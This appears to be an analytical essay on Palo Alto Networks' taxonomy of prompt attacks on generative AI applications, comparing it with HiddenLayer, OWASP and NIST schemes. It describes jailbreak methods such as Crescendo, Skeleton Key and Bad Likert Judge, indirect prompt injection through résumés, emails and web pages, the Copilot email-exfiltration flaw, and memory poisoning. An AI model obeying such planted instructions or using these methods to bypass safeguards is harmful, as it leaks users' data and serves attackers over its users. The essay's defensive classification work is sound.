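# Unit 42's Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Generative AI Applications

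## The report and its four categories of impact

A prompt attack is input crafted to make a language-model application do something its developer or user did not intend. The language model generates text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. People direct it with prompts, usually in ordinary language, and attackers can do the same. Security researchers began to treat prompt attacks as a distinct problem in September 2022, and by 2025 they had described more than thirty ways to carry them out.

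*Securing GenAI*, a white paper that the American cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks released on 9 April 2025, classifies prompt attacks by what they achieve. The reseller NTT hosts a copy of the full text. The 18 listed authors include security researchers, machine-learning engineers, two people from product management and the general manager of the network security business. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, published a condensed version that keeps the categories but omits the sample prompts, references and tables of test results.

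The white paper is also marketing. The executive summary introduces AI Runtime Security, a company product that inspects the inputs and outputs of AI models, and the paper's diagram of a typical application marks where that product intercepts traffic. The chapter on defences names several more of the company's products. Palo Alto Networks' same-day announcement, *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* (2025), highlights a success rate of 88% for some attacks. A company that sells detection software has a reason to make the threat look large. That incentive matters more for the success rates and the advice than for the definitions, which readers can judge on their merits.

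### The parts of an application

In an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy, the application code provides the chat window and assembles the text that goes to the model. That text includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before anything the employee types. The model then generates an answer. The developer may use a general-purpose model or train one further for the job, and some applications combine several models.

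The policies are stored in a dataset. When a user asks a question, the application finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers often store the passages in a vector database, which represents text as lists of numbers so that searches are fast and accurate. They may also connect tools, which are functions that query a database or call an outside service, and they often let the model choose the tool and fill in its inputs. The last component is the user, which can be a person or another program.

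Much of what reaches the model therefore never passes through the chat window. Palo Alto Networks argues that a security team must inspect what passes between the model, the documents and the tools, as well as the user's input and the final answer. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because its product sits at those points, but the argument is correct, since a document containing hostile text can reach the model after an innocent question.

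An agent is an application that plans a task and carries it out over many steps, largely on its own. It uses the same parts and adds long-term memory and the ability to break a task into steps and review its own work. The company's example is a group of agents that takes in sales leads, plans how to approach each one, sends the emails and answers the replies.

An agent's memory and tools give attackers more targets. An instruction that an attacker gets into the agent's memory can keep shaping its behaviour long after the original conversation, for instance by making it choose a particular service regardless of what the user wants. An attacker who extracts the descriptions of an agent's tools can try to call those tools with harmful inputs, such as a database command in a field meant for booking details.

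### Instructions and data in one stream

All of this would matter less if a model could reliably tell its developer's instructions from everyone else's text. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an early demonstration that it could not. Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to output a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 followed it. Goodside then added a warning to his instructions that the text might contain tricks and that the model should translate it regardless, but GPT-3 output the taunt again.

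Willison, a programmer, traced the problem to how developers were building products on GPT-3. They joined a fixed instruction to the user's input and sent the combined text to the model. He proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor enters text that a website joins to a database command, and the database runs that text as part of the command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design.

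More than two years later, the position had not improved much. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. A database handles commands and data by different mechanisms, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to prioritize instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. Both measures make attacks harder, but neither creates a boundary that the model enforces. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a type of flaw that lets an attacker get a privileged program to act for them.

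### Direct and indirect attacks

An attacker can send a hostile prompt straight to the application, which is a direct attack, or plant it in data that the application will read, which is an indirect attack. The victim of an indirect attack may be a user who has done nothing unusual. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

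They found that instructions hidden from human readers on a web page could affect the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser when it read the page. An attacker could also email the instructions to an assistant that processes the inbox, or put them in a code repository that a code-completion model draws on. Another of their cases doesn't quite fit either of Palo Alto Networks' definitions, under which an attack is direct if the attacker sends the prompt and indirect if the attacker plants it in the application's data sources. In this case, a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware that it contains a prompt, so the victim enters the prompt through the chat window.

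An attack's route does not determine its impact, although people often blend the two. Google, for example, describes a direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot, which means getting it to produce restricted output. But a planted document can also jailbreak a chatbot, and a user typing directly may instead be trying to extract the system prompt. It therefore helps to record the route separately from the category of impact.

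Indirect attacks have since appeared on live websites, though there is less evidence of successful attacks than of attempts. In March 2026 Unit 42 published a follow-up, *Fooling AI Agents*, on hidden prompts found on such sites. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often models complied with prompts from the web and found rates of up to 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the input kept the page's structure. Eight per cent is a low rate for a single attempt, but many systems can read the same planted prompt without any more work from the attacker.

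### The four categories

Palo Alto Networks sorts prompt attacks into goal hijacking, guardrail bypass, information leakage and infrastructure attack.

Goal hijacking makes the model pursue the attacker's task instead of the one the application or its user intended. In the white paper's example, a job applicant hides instructions in a résumé to improve the odds of passing an automated first screening. This need not break any safety rule, because a favourable assessment is a normal output for a screening tool, even when hidden instructions caused it. An attacker can also hijack a RAG application's goal by poisoning the documents it retrieves, some of which come from the open web, where anyone can publish.

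The phrase "goal hijacking" is older than the white paper and used to mean something narrower. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) used it for attacks that made GPT-3 print a string chosen by the attacker. On one version of the model, they succeeded 58.6% of the time with a hostile sentence about humans and 70% with a harmless string. Printing a fixed phrase is much simpler than skewing a hiring decision, so it matters which sense a published figure for goal hijacking refers to.

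In the white paper, a guardrail is a restriction that comes from the system prompt, the model's training or a monitor that checks the input. Guardrail bypass covers any attempt to get around one. The example is an encoded request. A filter that looks for forbidden wording finds none, but the model may still be able to decode the request and act on it. The consequences depend on what the guardrail was protecting. The company mentions toxic content, malicious scripts and misuse of a plugin's permissions. Guardrail bypass is therefore an odd fit in a list of consequences, because it is often a step toward some other harm.

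In information leakage, the attacker gets data that should have stayed private. In the white paper's common case, the attacker extracts the system prompt, which may contain work the developer regards as proprietary and also shows what restrictions to work around. Perez and Ribeiro called this "prompt leaking" and achieved it in 23.6% of attempts with their best wording. Users had already done it in public. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and Willison recorded how a user got it to disclose its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. Palo Alto Networks' category also includes "leak replay", in which a prompt draws out sensitive material from the model's training data or earlier sessions.

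Infrastructure attacks harm the computing systems behind the application. For example, a user can submit a short request to repeat something 100,000 times, and the model may keep generating text at the operator's expense until it fills its context window (the maximum amount of text it can handle at once) or the server cuts it off. Attacks can be more serious when an application executes commands that the model writes. An attacker who can influence those commands can run code on the operator's machines, for instance to delete files.

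In the white paper, the four categories can overlap because an attack that hijacks the application's goal can leak information or damage infrastructure as a result.

### The case for sorting by impact

The white paper's second scheme sorts attacks by technique: prompt engineering, social engineering, obfuscation and knowledge poisoning. Palo Alto Networks says in its announcement that impact comes first because techniques "evolve over time" and most people who work with AI care more about what an attack does to them than about how the attacker worded it. A bank, for example, wants to keep customer records private whether the attacker uses a cipher or an emotional appeal.

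Greshake and colleagues had used the same reasoning two years earlier, when they classified threats rather than techniques so that their taxonomy would still apply as techniques and models improved. But they divided the threats differently, into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Palo Alto Networks' four categories don't include fraud, so an analyst using them would probably have to file it under goal hijacking.

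David C's analysis gives a better argument for starting from impact than the company does. If developers cannot fully prevent prompt injection, they have to plan for the attacks that succeed. David C advises them to assume that an attacker could do whatever direct access to the application's tools would allow. A team can work out those consequences before anyone invents the next attack technique.

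The four categories do not indicate how severe an attack is. Unit 42's 2026 follow-up again separates what attackers want from how they build the prompt, but also grades their aims by severity. Making a model repeat a nonsense word thousands of times is rated low, while running commands that exhaust a server's processor is rated critical, though both are infrastructure attacks under the 2025 scheme. Goal hijacking ranges from an unwanted flan recipe in the model's answer (low) to an unauthorised payment (high). Anyone who uses the four categories to set priorities will also need a severity scale.

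The consequences of prompt attacks also change, though more slowly than the techniques. Unit 42 described several of the aims it found on live websites as previously undocumented, including evading AI review of advertisements and triggering unauthorised transactions. A prompt can trigger a payment only after someone has given the model a way to make payments. The broad categories can cover such cases, partly because goal hijacking includes almost any misdirected action.

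Palo Alto Networks describes its taxonomy as "classifying all known and emerging prompt attacks". It says its findings confirm this and points to a chart in which it assigns more than thirty attack methods to the four categories. The company chose the methods and assigned them itself, so the chart shows that the categories can cover the attacks on its own list. It is weaker evidence that they can cover attacks nobody has seen yet, or that two analysts would put the same incident in the same category.

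## Assigning a technique and an impact to an attack

Two analysts are more likely to label an incident the same way if they answer the same questions in the same order. Palo Alto Networks defines its labels but gives no procedure for applying them. Its definitions suggest this one:

1. Find out who supplied the hostile text and whether the attack was direct or indirect.
2. Name the technique and the approach. A technique is a general strategy, and an approach is a specific way of carrying it out. One prompt can combine several of each.
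3. Name every impact, and say what each one affected: the task the model dropped, the restriction it broke, the data that got out or the system that suffered.
4. Work out which impact led to which.

### The four techniques

Prompt engineering exploits the way a model processes text. Palo Alto Networks lists 14 approaches under this technique. In payload splitting, the attacker breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments and has the model reassemble them. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, so that the model continues the pattern. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that the attacker adds to the end of a request. Attackers can use software to search for strings that make a particular response more likely.

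Social engineering uses deception and persuasion on the model. Unit 42 gives the example of a prompt that impersonates a trusted authority. Crescendo is one of the 13 approaches. The attacker opens with an innocent question and moves gradually toward the forbidden topic over several turns. In Skeleton Key, the attacker asks the model to put a warning on dangerous answers instead of refusing. In Bad Likert Judge, the attacker has the model grade text for harmfulness and then write an example for each grade. The example for the most harmful grade may contain the material the attacker wanted.

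Obfuscation disguises an instruction to get it past a filter. An attacker can encode the text, reverse its letters, or draw a key word with keyboard characters. Another of the seven approaches is to translate the request into a language that is rare in training data, because the model may apply its restrictions less reliably there.

Knowledge poisoning contaminates the model's training data or the sources the application uses. In a RAG application, an attacker can plant a few passages that produce a chosen answer to a chosen question. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker inserts a hidden behaviour during training and later triggers it with a special input.

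The line between prompt engineering and social engineering is hard to draw. In a "system mode" attack, the prompt pretends that the model has switched into a privileged state. Palo Alto Networks lists this as prompt engineering, but in its test results it pairs system mode with character role-play, which it lists as social engineering. *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42's 2026 study of live websites, classes similar claims about a "developer mode" as social engineering, along with a hidden request to ignore earlier instructions and repeat a word millions of times. The white paper uses nearly identical wording about earlier instructions to illustrate a prompt-engineering approach. Comparing technique labels from two reports, even two from the same company, therefore requires checking how each team applied them.

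### From approach to impact

The white paper's mapping table has 35 rows, 34 for approaches and one for knowledge poisoning. For 33 of the rows, the text also has a line naming the impact. The exceptions are knowledge poisoning and "output obfuscation", which the white paper never defines. Guardrail bypass appears in 27 of the 33 lines, goal hijacking in 20, information leakage in 16 and infrastructure attack in 3. These impacts combine as follows.

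| Impacts named | Approaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking, guardrail bypass, information leakage | 12 | Payload splitting, character role-play, reversed text |
| Goal hijacking, guardrail bypass | 7 | Crescendo, Skeleton Key |
| Guardrail bypass | 7 | Repeated tokens, pictures made of characters |
| Information leakage | 2 | Prompt leakage, leak replay |
| Infrastructure attack | 2 | Remote code execution, repeat-instruction attacks |
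| Goal hijacking | 1 | Objective manipulation |
| Guardrail bypass, information leakage | 1 | Indirect reference |
| Information leakage, infrastructure attack | 1 | System mode |

The white paper assigns guardrail bypass to 27 of its 33 approaches, so an analyst could match it that often by giving every approach that label without reading the definitions. The mapping is especially weak at separating guardrail bypass from goal hijacking. Palo Alto Networks says that goal hijacking need not involve a guardrail bypass, yet 19 of the 20 entries that list goal hijacking also list guardrail bypass.

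Some of this overlap makes sense because role-play and payload splitting are ways of getting a model to comply, and the impact depends on what the attacker asks for. The analyst therefore has to determine the impacts from the incident itself and use the table only as a list of possibilities to check.

Some differences between rows are harder to justify. Encoded text and reversed text have three impacts each, while ciphers and pictures made of characters have only guardrail bypass. All four disguise an instruction, and the disguise does not limit what an attacker can request. The number of rows that list an impact is also a poor guide to how common it is. Infrastructure attack appears in only three rows, but attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the attacker aims that Unit 42 recorded on live websites.

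### The Copilot flaw, step by step

One of the white paper's two case studies concerns a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Palo Alto Networks dates the flaw's discovery to August 2024, but that is when Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who found it, made it public. He had reported the full attack to Microsoft in February.

Rehberger described the attack in *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the user asked Copilot about the email, it followed the instructions and searched for other messages without asking permission. It then copied their contents into a link as invisible characters. If the user clicked the link, the contents went to the attacker's server. Rehberger demonstrated the attack by stealing sales figures and login codes for Slack,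 a workplace messaging service.

The first step classifies the attack as indirect because an outsider supplied the text by email, even though the user's own question triggered it.

The technique is harder to assign because the attack has features of several. The redirection fits objective manipulation, a prompt-engineering approach. The email also contained a worked example of the encoding, which resembles the white paper's few-shot approach. The invisible characters suggest obfuscation, but Palo Alto Networks describes special characters as a way to hide harmful instructions, and here they hid the stolen data. "Output obfuscation" sounds closer, but without a definition an analyst can only guess whether it applies.

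A planted email could also count as knowledge poisoning, because the white paper's definition is broad enough to include malicious data in any external source the application uses. On that reading, almost every indirect attack would be knowledge poisoning, and the technique label would only repeat the first step. The label is more useful if it is kept for corrupted content that the model treats as fact, and planted instructions are classified by how they work.

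The attack clearly caused goal hijacking, because Copilot replaced the user's task with the attacker's, and information leakage, because private messages left the mailbox. An analyst should add guardrail bypass only after identifying a restriction that the attack got around. Rehberger's account doesn't describe one, because Copilot ran its searches automatically.

The hijacking led to the leak after the user clicked a link, so a defender can still prevent the leak once the hijacking has succeeded. Rehberger advised Microsoft to stop Copilot from calling tools automatically, from displaying hidden characters, and ideally from displaying links at all. By the time he published, links no longer appeared and his exploits had stopped working, although prompt injection was still possible.

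### Where the categories strain

Guardrail bypass is the hardest impact to assign because it is often a step toward another harm. It is the whole harm only when the forbidden output is itself the problem, such as when a company's public chatbot produces abusive text.

Some approaches have the opposite fault, because their names describe outcomes. "Prompt leakage" means that the attacker obtained the system prompt, and "remote code execution" means that the attacker got code to run, but neither term describes how the attacker did it. A system prompt can leak after a plain request, a role-play or an encoded instruction, so an analyst who records "prompt leakage" as the technique has only repeated the impact.

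Other rows omit impacts that appear in their own definitions. A repeated-token attack puts a long run of the same characters into the prompt, while a repeat-instruction attack asks the model to produce one. According to Palo Alto Networks, both can make a model leak training data, but the table lists only guardrail bypass for the first and infrastructure attack for the second. An analyst relying on the table could miss a privacy breach in either case.

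A more basic objection is that knowledge poisoning does not require a malicious prompt, although Palo Alto Networks presents its techniques as ways of creating one. Someone who corrupts a training set need not send the application anything. It is easier to justify classifying a backdoor as a prompt attack, because the attacker must eventually enter the trigger, whereas false information in training data can surface when any user asks an ordinary question.

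The white paper's second case study raises several of these problems. In November 2024 a trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on pump.fun, a trading site on the Solana blockchain. ChatGPT wrote code that sent his wallet's private key to a scam address, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trader's requests were ordinary. Pump.fun offered no official interface for trading programs, and scammers had spread documentation for a fake one across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust.

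Palo Alto Networks calls this "backdoor knowledge poisoning" and attributes it to ChatGPT's web search, but the white paper defines a backdoor as something an attacker inserts during training. The white paper cites CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, which includes an editor's note that also points to web search. The editor concluded that ChatGPT had failed to recognise a scam link and that the case did not seem to be AI poisoning.

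Contaminated training data could have had the same effect. Chen and colleagues gave four models innocuous coding requests with no search tool, and 4.24% of the resulting code contained malicious addresses. Seven newer models produced such code for 12.7% to 43.8% of a smaller set of requests. Both results overstate the risk in everyday programming because the team based its requests on the contents of known scam sites. The smaller set also contained only requests that had misled all four original models. The experiment doesn't show where the trader's scam address came from, but neither explanation involves a hidden trigger, so plain knowledge poisoning is the better label.

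The impact is also unclear, and careful analysts could choose any of three categories. Palo Alto Networks discusses the case under infrastructure attack, although the attack damaged none of OpenAI's systems and the trader bore the loss. Goal hijacking fits loosely, since the code served the thieves while appearing to do what the trader wanted. Information leakage is also arguable because the key got out, but the trader's own script sent it.

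Palo Alto Networks allows an attack to have several impacts and expects the taxonomy to keep evolving, which answers some of these objections. Multiple labels settle whether the Copilot flaw was hijacking or leakage, for example, and a later edition could easily add the missing impact to repeated-token attacks. The guardrail bypass category is harder to fix. For a single incident, recording the order of impacts shows whether a bypass was the harm itself or a step toward it, but a yearly count of bypasses would still combine the two.

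### HiddenLayer's revision

HiddenLayer, another AI security company, found a similar problem in its own scheme and rebuilt part of it. *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) separated the techniques visible in a prompt from the attacker's objectives, which an analyst usually has to infer. The first version had a flat list of nine objectives, including jailbreaking, task redirection, data leakage and evading filters.

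A year later, Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, acknowledged that the list had mixed intents, impacts, types of failure and methods. Evading a filter, for example, is usually a means to another goal. HiddenLayer replaced the list with specific objectives grouped under three broad impacts: loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Task redirection, unauthorised tool use and violations of content policy are separate objectives under integrity.

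A similar revision of Palo Alto Networks' scheme would leave information leakage almost unchanged, as a loss of confidentiality. Goal hijacking would become a loss of integrity. Guardrail bypass would remain an impact only where the forbidden output was itself the harm, and would otherwise move to the list of methods. Infrastructure attack would probably split, because exhausting a server makes it unavailable, while running code on it can also expose or alter data.

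One advantage of Palo Alto Networks' categories is that an analyst can often check whether data left a system, whereas an attacker's intent, as Lu notes, is not directly observable. If the attack fails, this advantage disappears because the analyst has to infer the intended impact from the prompt.

### Agents and later attacks

The white paper connects three agent-specific problems to the same four impacts. Corrupting an agent's memory can hijack its goal and can also bypass guardrails, because agents may store their restrictions in memory. Extracting an agent's tool descriptions is information leakage. An attacker who then calls those tools directly can get around the agent's restrictions or damage the infrastructure.

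With memory corruption, the harm may come long after the attack. In December 2025 the security company Varonis reported a flaw in Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026. As United Nations University describes it, when a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text could write an attacker's directives into Copilot's memory. The directives survived password changes and could later make Copilot play down security warnings. An analyst who examined only the conversation about the web page might see only a summary, so the record should cover both how the directives were planted and what they later did.

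The four categories only partly fit Unit 42's later findings. Unit 42's *AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats* (May 2025) describes nine attacks on a mock investment assistant made up of three agents. The researchers built the assistant once in each of two software frameworks and concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design and configuration rather than the frameworks. They classified the attacks using a list of threats from OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, and did not use the white paper's four impacts.

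All nine attacks could count as information leakage, since each exposes something private. But the exposed material ranges from the names of the assistant's agents to a token that could give an attacker access to the company's cloud services, so the category, though correct, is little help to a security team deciding which attack to deal with first.

One of the nine also has no obvious technique. The attacker asks for another customer's transaction by its number, and the assistant retrieves it because the tool doesn't check who is asking. Unit 42 notes that this needs no specially crafted input. An analyst can name the impact and the faulty tool but, with no trick or disguise in the request, would struggle to choose among the four techniques.

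For its March 2026 study, Unit 42 built a new taxonomy and cited the 2025 guide only for its jailbreak techniques. The new taxonomy separates how an attacker hides a prompt in a page from how the attacker words it. This distinction is useful because white text on a white background hides a prompt from people, while an encoded instruction evades filters. The 2025 guide classes both as obfuscation. Many attackers on live sites used neither method. Visible plain text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Because social engineering made up 85.2% of the jailbreak methods, the technique label does little to distinguish one live attack from another.

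The 2026 taxonomy lists 13 attacker aims, and each can go into one of the four impact categories. Three are infrastructure attacks, two are information leakage, and one, getting a scam past an AI moderator, is guardrail bypass. The other seven are goal hijacking. In one of these, a website deliberately triggers an assistant's safety filter so that the assistant refuses to read the page. The model breaks no restriction, but the user doesn't get the help they asked for. Goal hijacking also includes unauthorised payments, so an incident record needs to state the specific aim as well as the category.

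## Translating the categories into OWASP and NIST terms

Palo Alto Networks' four impacts have no OWASP or NIST identifiers, so anyone reporting in those terms has to match them by comparing definitions. This takes judgement because the three schemes classify different things. Palo Alto Networks sorts prompt attacks by result and method. OWASP, the software security non-profit, ranks risks to applications that use language models, including some risks that need no attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs.

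### OWASP's 2026 list

The white paper appeared while OWASP's 2025 list, dated November 2024, was current. OWASP (2026) published the next edition, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, on 3 August 2026 ("LLM" stands for large language model). Respan, a company that sells security testing for AI agents, compares the editions entry by entry. The new order is as follows, with each entry's 2025 position in brackets:

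1. Prompt injection (1): input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend.
2. Sensitive information disclosure (2): confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel.
3. Excessive agency (6): the model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, so a bad output can become a damaging action.
4. Supply chain (3): a compromised model, dataset or other outside component enters the application.
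5. Data and model poisoning (4): someone corrupts the model or its data, during training or later.
6. Unbounded consumption (10): uncontrolled use exhausts capacity, runs up costs or lets someone copy the model.
7. Misinformation (9): wrong or misleading output looks credible enough to influence a decision or an automated action.
8. Hidden context exposure (7, as "system prompt leakage"): someone extracts material that the application gives the model but does not show the user.
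9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (8): flaws in the similarity search that selects passages for the model.
10. Improper output handling (5): another component uses the model's output without adequate checks.

Only the top two entries kept their positions in the 2026 edition, so an identifier without a year is ambiguous. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 one. Cyber Security News used the old number for unbounded consumption in an article about the new list. DeepStrike, a security company, found in November 2026 that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries. It is safest to take the number from the 2026 document and include the year, as in LLM06:2026.

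Some entries also changed in scope. Prompt injection now covers instructions hidden in images or audio, and instructions that persist in a model's memory. Hidden context exposure covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text as well as the system prompt. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the changes by the security vendor Invicti, also describes a new boundary between two lists. The LLM list covers a model as one component of an application, while a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers a model that acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. Many incidents fall on that boundary and need both lists.

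OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions only by a vote of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count "understates the risk". This is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would also be low if successful attacks were rare or if the databases tended to record attacks by their consequences, such as stolen data.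 Invicti concludes that the low counts mean the defences are working, but the data do not show that either. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incident count, and the weighting left it seventh.

First place on the list is therefore good evidence that practitioners worry about prompt injection, but weak evidence of how often it succeeds. It also isn't fully independent support for Palo Alto Networks' view of the threat, because the company contributes to the list, according to one of its product executives, whom OWASP (2026) quoted when it promoted the new edition in September.

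### NIST's goals and capabilities

NIST published its taxonomy in March 2025, a few weeks before the white paper, under the number AI 100-2e2025. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI. For generative AI they distinguish four attacker goals:

- Availability breakdown (NISTAML.01): stopping other people from using the system.
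- Integrity violation (NISTAML.02): making the system serve the attacker's purpose instead of its intended one.
- Privacy compromise (NISTAML.03): obtaining restricted information from the model or from data it can reach.
- Misuse enablement (NISTAML.04): getting around the owner's restrictions on how people may use the system.

The index of attacks uses slightly different names for some goals, such as "misuse violations", so the identifier is safer to cite. The index also has a fifth heading, supply chain attacks (NISTAML.05), which describes where an attack enters rather than the attacker's goal.

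The classification treats the attacker's capabilities separately. An attacker with query access can send prompts to the system, and one with resource control can change documents or web pages that the system reads at run time. Training data control lets the attacker insert or alter training examples, and model control lets the attacker change the model's parameters.

These capabilities are more precise than the white paper's division into direct and indirect attacks. Query access corresponds to a direct attack and resource control to an indirect one, but NIST also has a term for corrupting a training set, which is neither. The capabilities also help classify a case that Greshake and colleagues described, in which a user unknowingly pastes an attacker's prompt into a chatbot. The attacker controlled the copied text and never used the chatbot, so resource control is the closer match even though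 the text arrived through the chat window.

Under each goal, the index lists particular kinds of attack with identifiers, and the same identifier can appear under several goals. Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under all four, so an incident report that gives only that number omits the attacker's goal. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) appears under availability, integrity and privacy but not under misuse. A planted document that jailbreaks a chatbot has no exact place in the index, so an analyst would have to record the indirect injection and explain the misuse in words.

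"Mapped to NIST" can also refer to NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, which came out in July 2024 as a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It covers 12 broad risks of generative AI, from dangerous content to intellectual property, and deals with prompt injection under information security. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps the ten entries to nine other frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes AI 600-1 and the Risk Management Framework but not AI 100-2. A company that has used the appendix may have a sound link to NIST's risk management guidance but still no NIST label for an attack. NIST posts updates to AI 100-2 on the document's web page, so a record should give the edition as well as the identifier.

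### The closest matches

The table below matches the white paper's impacts and its knowledge poisoning technique to OWASP and NIST terms. Three of the white paper's categories have two rows each because OWASP or NIST divides them.

| Palo Alto Networks | OWASP 2026 | OWASP 2025 | NIST AI 100-2e2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | LLM01 Prompt injection | LLM01 | Integrity violation (.02), through prompt injection (.018) or indirect prompt injection (.015) |
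| Guardrail bypass | LLM01 Prompt injection | LLM01 | Misuse enablement (.04), if the forbidden output is the aim |
| Information leakage: system prompt, tool descriptions | LLM08 Hidden context exposure | LLM07 (system prompt only) | Privacy compromise (.03), prompt extraction (.035) |
| Information leakage: user data, memorised training data | LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | Privacy compromise (.03), connected resources (.039) or training data attacks (.037) |
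| Infrastructure attack: exhausted resources | LLM06 Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | Availability breakdown (.01) |
| Infrastructure attack: unauthorised code | LLM10 Improper output handling, LLM03 Excessive agency | LLM05, LLM06 | Integrity violation (.02) is nearest |
| Knowledge poisoning: training data | LLM05 Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | Data poisoning (.013), targeted poisoning (.024) or backdoor poisoning (.023) |
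| Knowledge poisoning: retrieved documents | LLM05 Data and model poisoning, LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM04, LLM08 | Indirect prompt injection (.015) is nearest |

Goal hijacking and guardrail bypass, which the white paper's own mapping hardly separates, share one OWASP entry, LLM01. This spares the analyst a difficult choice between them but loses information. A public chatbot that a user has provoked into abuse gets the same label as a screening tool that favours a dishonest applicant.

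NIST does separate them, and it draws the line in a more useful place than the white paper does. An attack counts as misuse enablement when the attacker wants the forbidden output itself. If someone encodes a request to get past a filter and then extracts customer records, the goal is privacy compromise and the bypass is only a step. The drawback is that the analyst has to infer the attacker's goal.

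OWASP divides information leakage by what was leaked. Customer records are sensitive information, and the application's own instructions are hidden context. A system prompt that contains a password belongs under both entries. The 2026 edition fits agents better because its hidden context entry includes tool descriptions, while the 2025 entry was about system prompts.

These OWASP categories do not map neatly back to Unit 42's. Infosecurity Magazine explains that sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) often begins by accident, when users enter confidential data that the application later exposes to someone else. An analyst who counted every LLM02 incident as an information leakage attack would overstate the number of attacks. Unbounded consumption is also an imperfect match because it includes copying a model through repeated queries, which exhausts no resources and is closer to information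 leakage.

Infrastructure attack is the hardest category to translate cleanly. Exhausting a server fits one entry in each scheme. When an attacker gets code to run, the OWASP label depends on the flaw that allowed it. The label is improper output handling if the application executed the model's text without checking it, and excessive agency if the model had a tool for running code with more permissions than it needed. Both can apply. NIST's index for generative AI has no entry for code execution. Integrity violation is the nearest goal because the system does what the attacker wants, but code that deletes files also damages availability, and code that copies them compromises privacy.

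OWASP's entries also help to divide up the white paper's very broad knowledge poisoning technique. Planted instructions fall under prompt injection, planted falsehoods under data poisoning, and attacks that exploit the search itself under vector and embedding weaknesses. Respan notes that many attacks of this last kind work even if the retrieved text contains no instructions.

The pump.fun case is easier to place on OWASP's list than among the four impacts. The trader trusted misleading code from ChatGPT, which is misinformation (LLM07:2026) however the scam address reached the model. NIST's label depends on how it did, which is unresolved. If the address came from contaminated training data, NIST's label would be data poisoning, and OWASP's data and model poisoning would also apply. If it came from a web search, the scammers had resource control in NIST's terms, but "indirect prompt injection"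 would be a misleading name because the fake documentation contained no instructions for the model.

### Two cases in three vocabularies

In the white paper's terms, the job applicant's hidden résumé instructions are an indirect attack that causes goal hijacking. OWASP calls this prompt injection (LLM01 in both editions). Its excessive agency entry also applies, but only if the screening tool can reject or advance applicants without a person's approval. In NIST's terms, the applicant used resource control to commit an integrity violation through indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). The case is easy to classify under all three schemes, but only OWASP's leads an analyst to consider how much power the tool had.

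The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, an indirect attack in which goal hijacking led to information leakage, is more complicated.

Four OWASP entries apply, one for each part of the system that failed:

- Prompt injection (LLM01), because Copilot followed instructions in an outsider's email.
- Excessive agency (LLM03), because it searched the mailbox without asking. This label is the most debatable, since searching mail is part of the assistant's job.
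- Improper output handling (LLM10), because the application displayed a link that contained hidden data.
- Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), because private messages reached the attacker.

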